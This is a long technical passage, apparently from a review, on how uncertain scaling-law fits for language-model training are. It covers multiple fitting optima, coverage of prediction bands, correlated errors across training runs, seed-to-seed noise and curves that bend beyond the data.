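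Mlodozeniec and Frei's results on four real ladders are more informative about ordinary practice. The ladders, of 81 to 149 runs each, came from Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3, Apple and the open Delphi project. They fitted the five-coefficient law with the standard recipe from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other fits with an equal or lower fitting error, and compared the fits' predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Within each ladder, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. They found these extremes with an ordinary local search, so the full ranges could be even wider.

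Poor optimization accounts for part of the disagreement. The standard fits had fitting errors between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible value, and when a fit is far above the minimum, many others do at least as well. A finer grid of starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points happened to give a better fit than 3,125.

A delta-method standard error misses disagreement between separate valleys because it describes only the one the optimizer ended in. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, refit each law from 64 starting points and divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts:

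total variance = average variance within each valley + variance between the valleys' predictions

Suppose two equally plausible fits each have a standard error of 1 percent, but their predictions are 6 percent apart. The variance within each fit is 1 and the variance between them is 9, so the total standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 percent. A band around either fit would use only its own 1 percent standard error. Even 3.2 percent would be a poor basis for a sup-t band, because the errors would cluster around two values instead of following a normal distribution.

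The division also helps a laboratory choose its next run, since a run that distinguishes between the valleys may be more useful than one that makes each fit more precise. Li and colleagues chose runs this way, taking cost into account, and with about 10 percent of the total training budget they often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the runs.

### Giving the envelope a coverage probability

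A prediction envelope has no fixed coverage probability because its tolerance is not tied to the noise. In the nine-run example, a least-squares fit of the floor law has three coefficients, so the smallest sum of squared residuals is typically about six times the noise variance. A 1 percent tolerance lets this sum rise by 0.06 times the noise variance, whereas a 95 percent likelihood interval for the loss at one compute level lets it rise by 3.84 times the noise variance. The envelope would therefore contain the true loss at that level only about 19 percent of the time, even if the true curve were a floor law. With 387 runs, the same tolerance would give about 95 percent coverage.

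Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that their analysis treats the measured losses as fixed and ignores the randomness of training. On the real ladders, the tolerance depended on how well the standard recipe happened to work.

A likelihood-ratio cutoff would replace the arbitrary tolerance with one based on the noise. Besiroglu and colleagues show how to do this for the Huber loss by giving the residuals a probability density proportional to e^(−Huber), with an adjustable scale. Minimizing the Huber loss then maximizes a likelihood. With five coefficients, the 95 percent region contains every fit whose log-likelihood is within 5.5 units of the best. This cutoff is half the 95 percent quantile of a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. The original Chinchilla coefficients are 42 units below the best, far outside the region.

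For the four real ladders, this cutoff would allow a fitting error roughly 4 to 7 percent above the minimum. The standard fit whose error was 180 percent above the minimum was therefore well outside the 95 percent region for its own runs. Where the excess was only 2 percent, Mlodozeniec and Frei's envelope would have been too narrow for a 95 percent band. The 14-fold and 146-fold ranges are a warning about the recipe, but they aren't confidence intervals.

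The chi-squared cutoff is accurate only if the residuals follow the assumed distribution. With a threshold of 0.001, that distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. If the noise is normal instead, a nominal 95 percent interval for the loss at one compute level would contain the true value only about 88 percent of the time in large samples.

Simulation can provide a better cutoff. The laboratory generates new ladders from its fitted curve with realistic noise and repeats the full fit on each one. For each ladder, it records the percentage by which the generating curve's fitting error exceeds the minimum. The 95 percent quantile of these values becomes the tolerance. If the law and the noise model are right, the region then contains the true coefficients about 95 percent of the time, and the envelope of its curves contains the whole true curve at least that often.

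### A bias that the standard error leaves out

Many laboratories avoid the five-coefficient search by fitting parabolas. At each of several compute budgets, they train models of different sizes, plot loss against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola. The lowest point of each parabola gives the best model size for that budget. They then plot these sizes against compute on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to estimate the best size for larger budgets.

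Czech and colleagues found that this method gives wrong answers even without noise. Under the floor law, the true curve at a fixed budget is symmetric only if α and β are equal. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the parabola's minimum is slightly off from the true one. If the tested sizes are centered on the best size at every budget, the allocation exponent is still right, but every predicted size is wrong by the same factor. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the error is 0.3 percent when the sizes range from half to twice the best one, and 4.1 percent when they range from a sixteenth to 16 times it.

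Laboratories don't know the best model size in advance, so the range of sizes they test is often not centered on it. If the offset changes with compute, the allocation exponent is wrong too, and the error grows the further the curve is extrapolated.

For Llama 3, Czech and colleagues compared the parabola method with a direct fit to the same digitized runs. At the model's full training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than the direct fit did. They estimate that training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. After they removed off-center runs and budgets with too little curvature, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

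New runs at the same sizes would repeat the bias, so a standard error doesn't include it. The bias affects a band for the loss much less than it affects the estimate of the best model size, because loss changes little near the best size. For the refitted Chinchilla law, the lowest point of a centered parabola gives a loss within about 0.2 percent of the true minimum, even with the widest range of sizes. Wasting 6.5 percent of the compute would raise the loss by well under 1 percent. The bias matters most for a laboratory that uses the fit to choose the size of its next model.

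### A safer fit for a sup-t band

A laboratory that wants a sup-t band for a floor law can avoid most of these problems by checking the fit before it calculates a critical value:

1. Search thoroughly. For a law in compute alone, try a fine grid of exponents and use weighted regression to find E and A at each one. With the Huber loss, add the errors instead of averaging them, tighten the stopping thresholds and start from many different points.
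2. Check convergence. Restart from the best fit with a different optimizer, and again after moving each coefficient by a few standard errors. The fitting error shouldn't fall any further, and the predicted loss at the target compute should change by much less than its standard error.
3. Refit every bootstrap sample fully, from several starting points. Besiroglu's team managed without a grid because its optimizer came very close to the minimum anyway. A laboratory can test whether the same is true of its own ladder by adding starting points to a hundred of the refits and seeing whether the standard errors change.
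4. Keep the near-ties. Record every distinct fit below the simulated likelihood cutoff, and compare its prediction at the target compute with the sup-t band.
5. Find the highest and lowest curves in the likelihood region. If they roughly match the sup-t band, the linear approximation is adequate. If they extend well beyond it, report the region's limits instead.

Branch and bound can make the last step rigorous for a short ladder. In Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example, each limit for the three-coefficient law took at most 45 seconds to certify. Envelopes for five-coefficient laws at tight tolerances needed more computation than they had available, so a laboratory fitting such a law to two inputs would have to use a local search from many starting points, which can miss the most extreme fits.

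## What happens when training runs are not independent measurements?

The standard errors for the nine hypothetical runs assume that each run's error is independent of the others'. Real runs often share data, settings, an evaluation set or part of their training, so they share some of their error. A sup-t band can account for this shared error if the covariance matrix Ω includes it, but the usual formulas leave it out.

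The effect on the band depends on which runs share an error. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the nine values of ln L, so its variance is

Var(b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − 20)(xⱼ − 20)·Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) / 15²

where eᵢ is the error of run i. Two runs on the same side of 10^20 FLOP raise this variance if they tend to err in the same direction. Two runs on opposite sides lower it, because a shared error then moves both ends of the line together instead of tilting it.

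Suppose the laboratory trained the nine runs in three batches of three neighbouring sizes and updated its software between batches. If errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, the slope's variance rises by 85 percent and its standard error by 36 percent. The table compares this case with other correlation patterns, keeping each run's noise at 1 percent.

| Runs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | Standard error of slope (independent = 1) | Standard error of height (independent = 1) | Standard error at 10^24 |
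|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09% |
| Three neighbouring sizes | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.48% |
| Every third size | 0.81 | 1.41 | 0.96% |
| All nine | 0.71 | 2.24 | 1.04% |

With neighbouring triples, a sup-t band that ignores the correlation contains the whole true line up to 10^24 only about 79 percent of the time. The slope's standard error is typically 26 percent too small when the noise is known and 37 percent too small when the noise is estimated from the residuals, because the fitted line partly follows the errors that neighbouring runs share. The laboratory could have avoided the problem by using each software version at small, medium and large sizes.

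### Checkpoints of a single run

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected data on 485 models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. Fitting a law to intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) as well as final losses substantially improved its predictions, provided that they dropped the start of training, but this improvement doesn't justify a smaller standard error.

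If the laboratory takes ten almost identical checkpoints from each of the nine runs and treats them as 90 independent measurements, the standard error falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, although the extra checkpoints add almost no new information. The resulting band up to 10^24 contains the true line only about 26 percent of the time.

Checkpoints from different stages of training are less alike. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, trained models from ten seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator and can determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. It compared the seeds' rankings during training with their final rankings. The rank correlation was 0.39 to 0.61 a tenth of the way through training and 0.65 to 0.81 just past the halfway point. If k checkpoints at the same compute level all had correlation ρ with one another,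 they would be equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.7, ten checkpoints are equivalent to about 1.4 runs, and adding more hardly helps.

Complete models can also share part of their training. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant for most of a long run and branched off shorter runs, lowering the rate over the last fifth of each. The branches ended at eight points between 6 and 200 billion tokens. This saved about half the compute, but any two branches of the same run share all their training up to the point where the earlier one splits off. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that the later two models separate, the less their predictions differ. They compared predictions rather than average losses, but their result suggests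 that late branches are far from independent.

Treating checkpoints or branches of the same long run as independent makes the band too narrow. Comparing two recipes doesn't fix this, because each recipe has its own long runs, whose errors don't cancel.

### Shared seeds and data order

Ajroldi's team used one seed and one stream of data for nearly all its experiments. Each point in the ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied also comes from one run, with one initialization seed and one data seed.

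*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides a rough estimate of how correlated the losses of runs with the same data order are. It reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model in each of three settings. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initialization and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Fixing the data order therefore removed about 14 percent of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.14 between runs that share it. This estimate is very uncertain, because a standard deviation from five runs has a standard error of about 35 percent. It also applies to only one model size.

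A correlation of 0.14 between every pair of the nine runs would raise the standard error of the line's height by 46 percent and lower that of the slope by 7 percent. Using the same data order for all runs therefore mainly shifts the curve up or down.

Sharing seeds can be useful when the laboratory compares two recipes. If each run of one recipe has a partner of the same size and seed in the other, the variance of the difference between the curves is

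s1² + s2² − 2·Cov(f̂1, f̂2)

and the errors that the partners share cancel. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.055, a correlation of 0.5 between partners would cut the standard error of the difference by 29 percent. At 10^24, the band for the second recipe's advantage would run from 1.9 to 7.0 percent instead of from 0.9 to 8.0 percent.

How much cancels depends on how similar the recipes are. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares three runs of a 124-million-parameter model that had the same effective learning rate and the same seeds for initialization and data order. Their loss curves differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Changing only the initialization or the data order moved the curve more than four times as far.

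Paired runs share less of their variation when their architectures differ. *LayerRoPE* (2026) used the same three seeds for each method. At 58 million parameters, the difference in loss between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.016, and neither method's own loss had a larger one. The correlation between paired runs was therefore at most about 0.5, though three seeds give only a loose estimate. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) also matches the dropout masks, which set the parts of the network that are randomly switched off during training. It fixed the pools of seeds before the experiments so that favourable ones couldn't be chosen afterwards.

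### Shared rules for the settings

A ladder usually needs a rule for adjusting the learning rate and batch size as models grow. If the rule gets worse with scale, every run has a little more avoidable loss than the one before it.

Suppose poor tuning doesn't affect the loss at 10^18 FLOP but raises it by 2 percent at 10^22, and the effect grows evenly with log compute. Because this error is a straight line, it lowers the fitted exponent from 0.05 to about 0.048, almost two standard errors, without changing the residuals. No method that uses only the residuals can detect it. At 10^24, the fitted line is 3 percent above the curve for well-tuned models, which puts that curve outside the sup-t band.

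Whether this is an error depends on which large run the line is meant to predict. The line correctly predicts the loss of a run that uses the same rule, provided the tuning keeps getting worse at the same rate. A properly tuned run should have a loss below the band.

The excess loss from imperfect settings may also accelerate. Ajroldi's team found that loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate and batch size near their best values, so if the settings drift steadily away from those values, the excess loss grows approximately with the square of the drift. With the same 2 percent excess at 10^22, the expected sum of squared residuals would rise only from 7 to 7.3 times the noise variance, too little to notice. Yet a run at 10^24 that followed the rule would land on average 1.8 percent above the fitted line.

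Existing rules for the best learning rate differ, but less than their formulas suggest. Ajroldi's team compares three, with model-size exponents ranging from −0.36 to −0.71. Two of them also depend on the amount of data, and if data grows in proportion to model size, the combined exponents are all between −0.33 and −0.41. The rules would then disagree by at most about 40 percent for a model a hundred times larger. Ajroldi's team found a similar average error, 37 percent, when it predicted the best learning rate for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from smaller ones.

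In Delphi, the Marin Community used one recipe to choose the settings at every compute budget, and registered a forecast for a 10^23 FLOP run before training it. The forecast, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, was within 0.2 percent of the final loss. This is good evidence that the recipe scales predictably, but it can't show how close the recipe is to the best possible one.

Many studies train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, or at one of a few ratios. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this makes the effects of model size and data hard to distinguish, especially if their exponents are nearly equal.

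When a laboratory compares two recipes, tuning errors cancel only if they affect both equally. *LayerRoPE* tuned each method separately at smaller sizes and extrapolated each method's best learning rate to one billion parameters. An error in either extrapolation could make one method appear better at that size.

### One evaluation set

Every run in a ladder is normally evaluated on the same held-out text. If that text is unusually difficult, all the losses are too high. This error mostly shifts the whole curve, so it barely appears in the residuals, and it largely cancels when recipes are compared on the same text. It doesn't matter if the laboratory only wants to predict the large model's loss on that text.

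Ajroldi's team measured this evaluation error for a 50-million-parameter model. On an evaluation set of 204,800 sequences, about 0.84 billion tokens, the average loss had a standard error of 0.00063. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027, more than four times as large. With a hundredth as many sequences, the evaluation error would be about 0.0063 and would exceed the variation between seeds.

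### Choosing the best run at each level

Many ladders include only the lowest loss at each size. Ajroldi's team tried at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size and data budget, and fitted its loss laws to the best results. The lowest of several noisy results tends to be low partly by chance. If 15 settings were equally good and the noise were 1 percent, the best result would be about 1.7 percent below the average. Real settings differ in quality, so the bias is usually smaller.

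If every level has the same number of similar candidates, selection lowers the whole curve by a constant amount. The slope is unaffected, and the bias cancels when comparing two recipes that were searched equally thoroughly. But laboratories usually try more settings at small sizes because large runs are expensive. If the bias in the nine-run example shrank evenly from 1.7 percent at 10^18 to zero at 10^22, the exponent would be too low by about 0.0019, or 1.7 standard errors, and the line would predict a loss 0.9 percent too high at 10^24.

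Selecting the lowest loss also makes the results look less noisy than single runs are. The lowest loss among 15 equally good settings varies only a little over half as much as the loss from a single run, so a prediction band based on the residuals would be too narrow for one new run. The laboratory can reduce both problems by retraining the winning setting with a new seed and using the new loss. It can also fit a smooth surface to the losses from all the settings and use the surface's minimum. Ajroldi's team did this to find the best settings but used the raw minima for its loss laws, to avoid adding the surface fit's error.

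### How much loss varies between seeds

Choshen's team cites variation of up to 3.5 or 4 percent between initializations, partly from a 2021 study, and treats this as roughly the best accuracy anyone should expect from a scaling law. Later experiments with language models found much smaller differences in most cases. For example, *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0033 across five seeds at an average loss of 2.628, or 0.13 percent. The paper's main result came from the seed that performed worst.

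| Experiment | Parameters | Seeds | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million | 5, initialization only | 0.0033 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | 5 | 0.0027 |
| *LayerRoPE* | 58 and 134 million | 3 | at most 0.016 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 5 | 0.0082 |

At a loss of about 3, these figures correspond to roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent, so the 1 percent noise in the nine-run example is somewhat high. With noise of 0.3 percent, the sup-t band at 10^24 would extend only 0.8 percent on each side. A tuning error of 1 or 2 percent would then matter far more than the random variation the band measures.

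The small standard deviations don't account for occasional failures. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but some runs were outliers. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), one of three seeds diverged in one experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A normal distribution with a small standard deviation describes such runs poorly.

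The Delphi suite has repeated seeds at much larger scales. According to *Meta Models* (2026), it has 81 runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three seeds each at 10^21 and 10^22, and one run at 10^23. A model fitted to the 81 smaller runs predicted the larger ones with average errors of 0.005 at 10^21 and 0.006 at 10^22. The predictions used only the runs' configurations, so if the three seeds at each scale shared a configuration, their losses differed by at most about 0.015 at 10^21 and 0.018 at 10^22.

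### Whether the noise changes with scale

This bound suggests that the noise doesn't grow dramatically with compute, but the evidence can't show whether it stays constant. Other experiments provide only indirect evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) trained 150 small networks for each training-set size on three tasks. With enough data, the standard deviation of the loss fell in proportion to the average loss, so the relative noise was constant. *The FID Lottery* likewise reports relative variation of 1 to 2 percent in an image-quality score at every model size.

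These results support constant noise in ln L, but language-model loss has a floor. If the noise were proportional to the loss above that floor, it would shrink as a share of total loss as the loss fell. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the share of the loss above the floor falls from 40 to 18 percent over the nine original budgets, so the noise in ln L would fall by more than half. For Delphi, Ravanbakhsh's team found that disagreement between the predictions of models trained with different seeds fell by about 37 percent for each tenfold increase in model size. Two models can disagree about many tokens and still have the same average loss, so this result doesn't settle whether the noise in ln L is constant either.

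Choshen's team suggests that large models may vary more, because adding one sometimes made predictions worse. But the team's main example is a single 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and one run isn't enough to tell random variation from a lasting difference.

Variation between seeds also depends on training settings. Ajroldi's team found up to three times as much at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model gave nearly the same loss, except at the highest constant learning rate, where some runs never fully recovered from sudden spikes in loss.

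Unequal noise makes an ordinary band too wide in some places and too narrow in others. Suppose the noise in the nine-run example rises steadily from 0.5 percent at 10^18 to 2 percent at 10^22. Using the average noise variance everywhere gives a standard error of 1.3 percent at 10^24, but the correct one is 1.7 percent, so the band is 23 percent too narrow. If the noise instead falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, the band at 10^24 is about 14 percent too wide.

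If the laboratory knows the noise at each level, it can weight each run by the inverse of its noise variance. This corrects the standard error and lowers it, to 1.4 percent when noise rises with scale and 0.8 percent when it falls. But the laboratory needs repeated runs to estimate the noise and choose the weights. The 95 percent interval for a standard deviation is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five seeds, and about 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

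### Correcting the standard error

The usual correction for shared errors is a cluster-robust covariance matrix. The laboratory puts runs that may share an error into the same cluster and assumes that different clusters are independent. For the slope of the nine-run line, the formula is

Var(b) ≈ Σ_g [Σ_{i in g} (xᵢ − 20)·rᵢ]² / 15²

where g stands for a cluster and rᵢ is the residual of run i. If the runs in a cluster err together, their terms add up before squaring and the estimated variance rises. The laboratory doesn't have to know the correlation, because with many clusters the formula averages over enough examples of it. The trade data behind one of the sup-t examples had 27,303 clusters.

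The batch-corrected variance estimate is based on only three software batches. The fitted line also absorbs much of the error shared within each batch, so the residuals understate it. When errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, the corrected formula gives on average 19 percent of the true variance, which makes the standard error 43 percent of its correct size. A common small-sample adjustment raises the standard error to 56 percent of its correct size, but the ordinary formula, which ignores the batches, gives 63 percent. The correction therefore narrows a band that is already too narrow.

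A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of single runs. For a ladder with many checkpoints, the laboratory would resample training runs and keep all the checkpoints from each. This prevents the false √10 gain in precision, though nine runs are still a small sample. Ajroldi's team drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of its runs as if they were independent, which leaves out any error that branches share.

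With three batches, even the cluster bootstrap has only 27 equally likely draws. Six of them reproduce the original ladder. Three others repeat a single batch three times, so the fitted line depends on only three runs within one tenfold range of compute. Each of those three draws has a 3.7 percent chance, more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval leaves out at each end, so one or two extreme draws can set the interval's limits.

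A random-effects model describes the dependence directly by giving each batch a random shift with variance τ² and each run its own noise with variance σ². The correlation between two runs in the same batch is then τ²/(τ² + σ²). The model can combine information from repeated seeds, batches and several recipes, but with three batches, only one degree of freedom is left for estimating τ² after the laboratory fits a line. A Bayesian version would still give an answer, but it would depend mostly on the prior assumed for τ.

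Most ladders can't be used to estimate the correlations between their runs' errors. Nine runs with one seed per size have 36 pairwise correlations but only seven degrees of freedom in their residuals, and each residual mixes individual and shared error that the ladder can't separate. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* notes that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon in larger-scale comparisons of training methods. Even ten seeds at each of two sizes, with matching data orders, would reliably reveal a correlation between the sizes only if it were large, because an observed value below about 0.63 wouldn't differ significantly from zero.

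Repeated seeds are still worth running to measure run-to-run noise separately. For the nine-run ladder, ten seeds at each of the five smallest sizes would add only about 9 percent to the compute. Choshen's team recommends training more models of different sizes instead of repeating sizes. That is sensible for improving the curve, but one seed at each new size can't show how the noise changes with size.

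Repeating runs with new seeds does little to reduce the errors that runs share. Training ten seeds at every size, with the same three software batches, would take ten times the compute and lower the slope's standard error by only 13 percent. The laboratory has to vary the causes of the shared errors. It can use a different data order for each size, spread software versions and hardware across the range of sizes, and check the settings at two or three large sizes.

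When the laboratory can't vary a cause, it can show how much the band depends on the unknown correlation. If the runs within each triple of neighbours have correlation ρ, the slope's standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 1.7ρ), which is never more than 1.64. To avoid assuming a value for ρ, the laboratory can average each triple and fit a line through the three averages. That leaves one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95 percent interval rises from 1.96 to 12.7. With a typical standard error, the interval for the exponent would be about 0.029 to 0.071 instead of 0.048 to 0.052. The wider interval still rules out a flat trend over the range of the runs, but is too wide to distinguish the ladder from most others.

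## What if the true curve bends beyond the data?

A sup-t band has its stated coverage only if the true curve belongs to the family that the laboratory fits. In the opposite case, called misspecification, the fit still settles down as runs accumulate, but it settles on the wrong curve. With least squares, it approaches the member g of the family that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

where f is the true curve and the sum covers the runs in the ladder. The error of the fit at any compute level then has two parts:

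f̂(x) − f(x) = [f̂(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)]

The band accounts for the sampling error, f̂ − g, but not for g − f, which depends on the formula and on the sizes of the runs. More runs at the same sizes narrow the band around g but don't change the distance from g to f.

Over the nine-run ladder, for example, a power law with an exponent of 0.08 and a floor of three-eighths of the loss at 10^20 FLOP is hard to tell from a straight line. If that power law is the true curve, the best straight line has an exponent of 0.05 and stays within 1 percent of the truth from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP the true loss is 6 percent above the line, but the sup-t band's half-width is only 2.6 percent, so the band contains the true loss there well under 1 percent of the time. Ten runs at each size would cut the half-width to 0.8 percent, but the line would still be 6 percent too low.

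The extra runs make the mistake easier to find. If the noise is known, a test of whether the average loss at each size departs from a straight line would reject the line about 19 percent of the time with nine runs and about 98 percent with ninety. A laboratory that runs this test and then adds a floor to the fitted curve gets a wider band that allows for the true curve. But no such test can detect a bend that begins above the largest run.

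Bryant and Liu give a real example of a stable but wrong fit. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, fitted the floor law to the runs that used less compute, and predicted the tenth that used the most. The typical error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.331, a factor of about 1.4 in the loss itself. In 95 percent of 200 bootstrap refits, this error was between 0.328 and 0.334, so the refits agreed closely on a curve that was far from the new runs.

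### A floor or no floor

Kaplan's compute law, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and Hoffmann's law, from the Chinchilla paper, are the best-known example of two formulas that agree over one range and separate beyond it. Kaplan's law is L = 26.4·C^(−0.05), with C in FLOP. Hoffmann's law, reduced to compute alone, has a floor of 1.69. Soon after the Chinchilla paper appeared, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* plotted approximate versions of both and pointed out how differently they behave at large scale. The table gives the losses from the published coefficients and from the later refit by Besiroglu's team.

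| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan, no floor | Hoffmann, floor of 1.69 | Refit, floor of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 1.96 |

Between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, the two published laws predict losses within about 2 percent of each other. Kaplan's prediction falls below Hoffmann's floor at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 10^24 it is 13 percent lower than Hoffmann's prediction.

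Some of the agreement is a coincidence, because the two teams measured different things. Kaplan's team used WebText2, a collection of web pages, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while Hoffmann's used MassiveText and a vocabulary of 32,000. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers as well as how predictable the text is. Unlike Hoffmann's team, Kaplan's also left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process, out of its parameter counts. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer models and found that this difference in counting alone accounts for much of the two papers' disagreement about the best model size.

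It is fairer to compare the formulas by fitting both to the same curve. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla law is exactly right, and a laboratory trains one model at every interval of 0.5 in log10 C, measures the losses without noise, and fits a pure power law to them.

| Runs in the fit | Fitted exponent | Predicted loss at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 to 10^20 | 0.068 | 1.35 |
| 10^18 to 10^22 | 0.053 | 1.62 |
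| 10^20 to 10^22 | 0.038 | 1.78 |

The true loss at 10^24 is 1.96, so even the best of these predictions is 9 percent too low. Yet the fitted line stays within 0.7 percent of the true curve between 10^20 and 10^22. Fitting the full ladder happens to give an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.050, although the true exponent of the falling part is 0.178.

Real models behave similarly. Barkeshli and his co-authors fitted loss against model size for six models from the open Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold. They conclude that the fit should be curved on log-log axes, although researchers commonly present it as a straight line.

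The floor law is only an approximation. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve in D for each model size in the Chinchilla data and found data exponents between about 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the two-input law has a single β of 0.37. The separate curves reduced the mean squared error from 4.8 × 10^−4 to 0.8 × 10^−4, partly because they have many more coefficients. A small neural network, which assumes no formula, had almost half the floor law's error on runs left out of the fit. But those runs came from the same range as the others, and there is no reason to expect such a flexible regression to be accurate far outside it.

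### The choice of fitting window

The fitted exponent in the table falls from 0.068 to 0.038 as the window moves up. A laboratory can check its formula in the same way, by dropping the smallest runs a few at a time, refitting, and seeing whether the prediction at the target drifts by more than sampling error allows. A steady drift means the curve bends in a way the formula can't fit. Refitting after dropping the largest runs is a harder test, because the laboratory can compare the predictions with the actual results of those runs.

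*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the Delphi ladder's power law from compute to bits per byte (loss per byte of text instead of per token) became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were held out of the fit. The choice of formula also matters. *Meta Models* compares forecasts of the seven largest Delphi runs, all made from the 81 smaller ones. The Marin team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018, while a standard floor law in N and D had an average error of 0.149, about eight times as large.

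Choosing the most convincing window after seeing the fits adds error that the band doesn't include, as does choosing among formulas. A laboratory can instead report the whole range of predictions, or choose the window before seeing the larger runs.

### Breaks that the ladder can't reveal

Some curves change exponent partway. The broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022, describes them with one extra factor for each break:

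L = E + A·C^(−a) · Πᵢ (1 + (C/kᵢ)^(1/sᵢ))^(−dᵢ·sᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the compute level of the break, sᵢ sets how gradual the break is, and dᵢ is the change in the exponent. The factor is close to 1 when C is far below kᵢ and close to (C/kᵢ)^(−dᵢ) when C is far above it, so the exponent changes from a to a + dᵢ. A negative dᵢ makes the curve flatter.

If the break is far above the largest run, its factor is 1 at every run in the ladder. The runs then contain no information about kᵢ, sᵢ or dᵢ, just as a flat ladder contains none about the exponent. As a result, the formula for the covariance matrix fails. Most laboratories would leave the break out of the model, which makes the band finite again by assuming that no break exists.

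In the nine-run example, a small break is enough to push the true curve outside the sup-t band. If the exponent fell from 0.050 to 0.044 just above 10^22 FLOP, the true loss at 10^24 would be at the edge of the band around the original line. If the exponent halved, the true loss at 10^24 would be 12 percent above the line.

Formulas with breaks help when the break is inside the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, fitted several formulas to the early part of published curves and used them to predict the rest. On image-classification curves, the broken law's typical error in the logarithm was 0.041, compared with 0.082 for a power law with a floor. On 16 curves with double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again, it was 0.047 compared with 0.114. But on 192 language-model curves from the collection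 of Choshen's team, the broken law had the larger error, 0.100 compared with 0.055. Its extra coefficients can fit a bend that isn't there, and the extrapolation then continues that bend.

A flat stretch of data is especially ambiguous because, as Lee's team points out, the curve may have reached its floor or may not yet have begun to fall. An equivalence test can show that the trend is flat over the runs, but that result is consistent with both explanations.

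### Changes of recipe or data supply

A fitted law describes one way of training. Bryant and Liu say their coefficients apply only if the architecture, the distribution of the training data and the recipe stay fixed. The recipe includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and method for choosing settings. If a laboratory improves its recipe between the ladder and the large run, the large run follows a different curve, and the band around the old one no longer applies.

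The change can affect the exponent as well as the height. Barkeshli's team found an exponent for model size of about 0.35 with standard settings and about 0.5 with maximal update parameterization, a rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates as a model gets wider. The two sets of experiments also differed in batch size and in the length of text the model processed at once, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

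A shortage of data can bend the curve even if the recipe stays the same. The floor law assumes that every training token is new. When a laboratory runs out of new text, it has to repeat some, and larger models then begin to memorize it. Bryant and Liu propose a law that separates the number of unique examples D from the total number seen, T:

L = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

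L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term of h represents overfitting and grows with model size. With a fixed amount of data, the loss therefore reaches a minimum at some model size and rises beyond it, no matter how much compute is used. With all 60,000 training images of digits, the minimum was at around 250,000 parameters.

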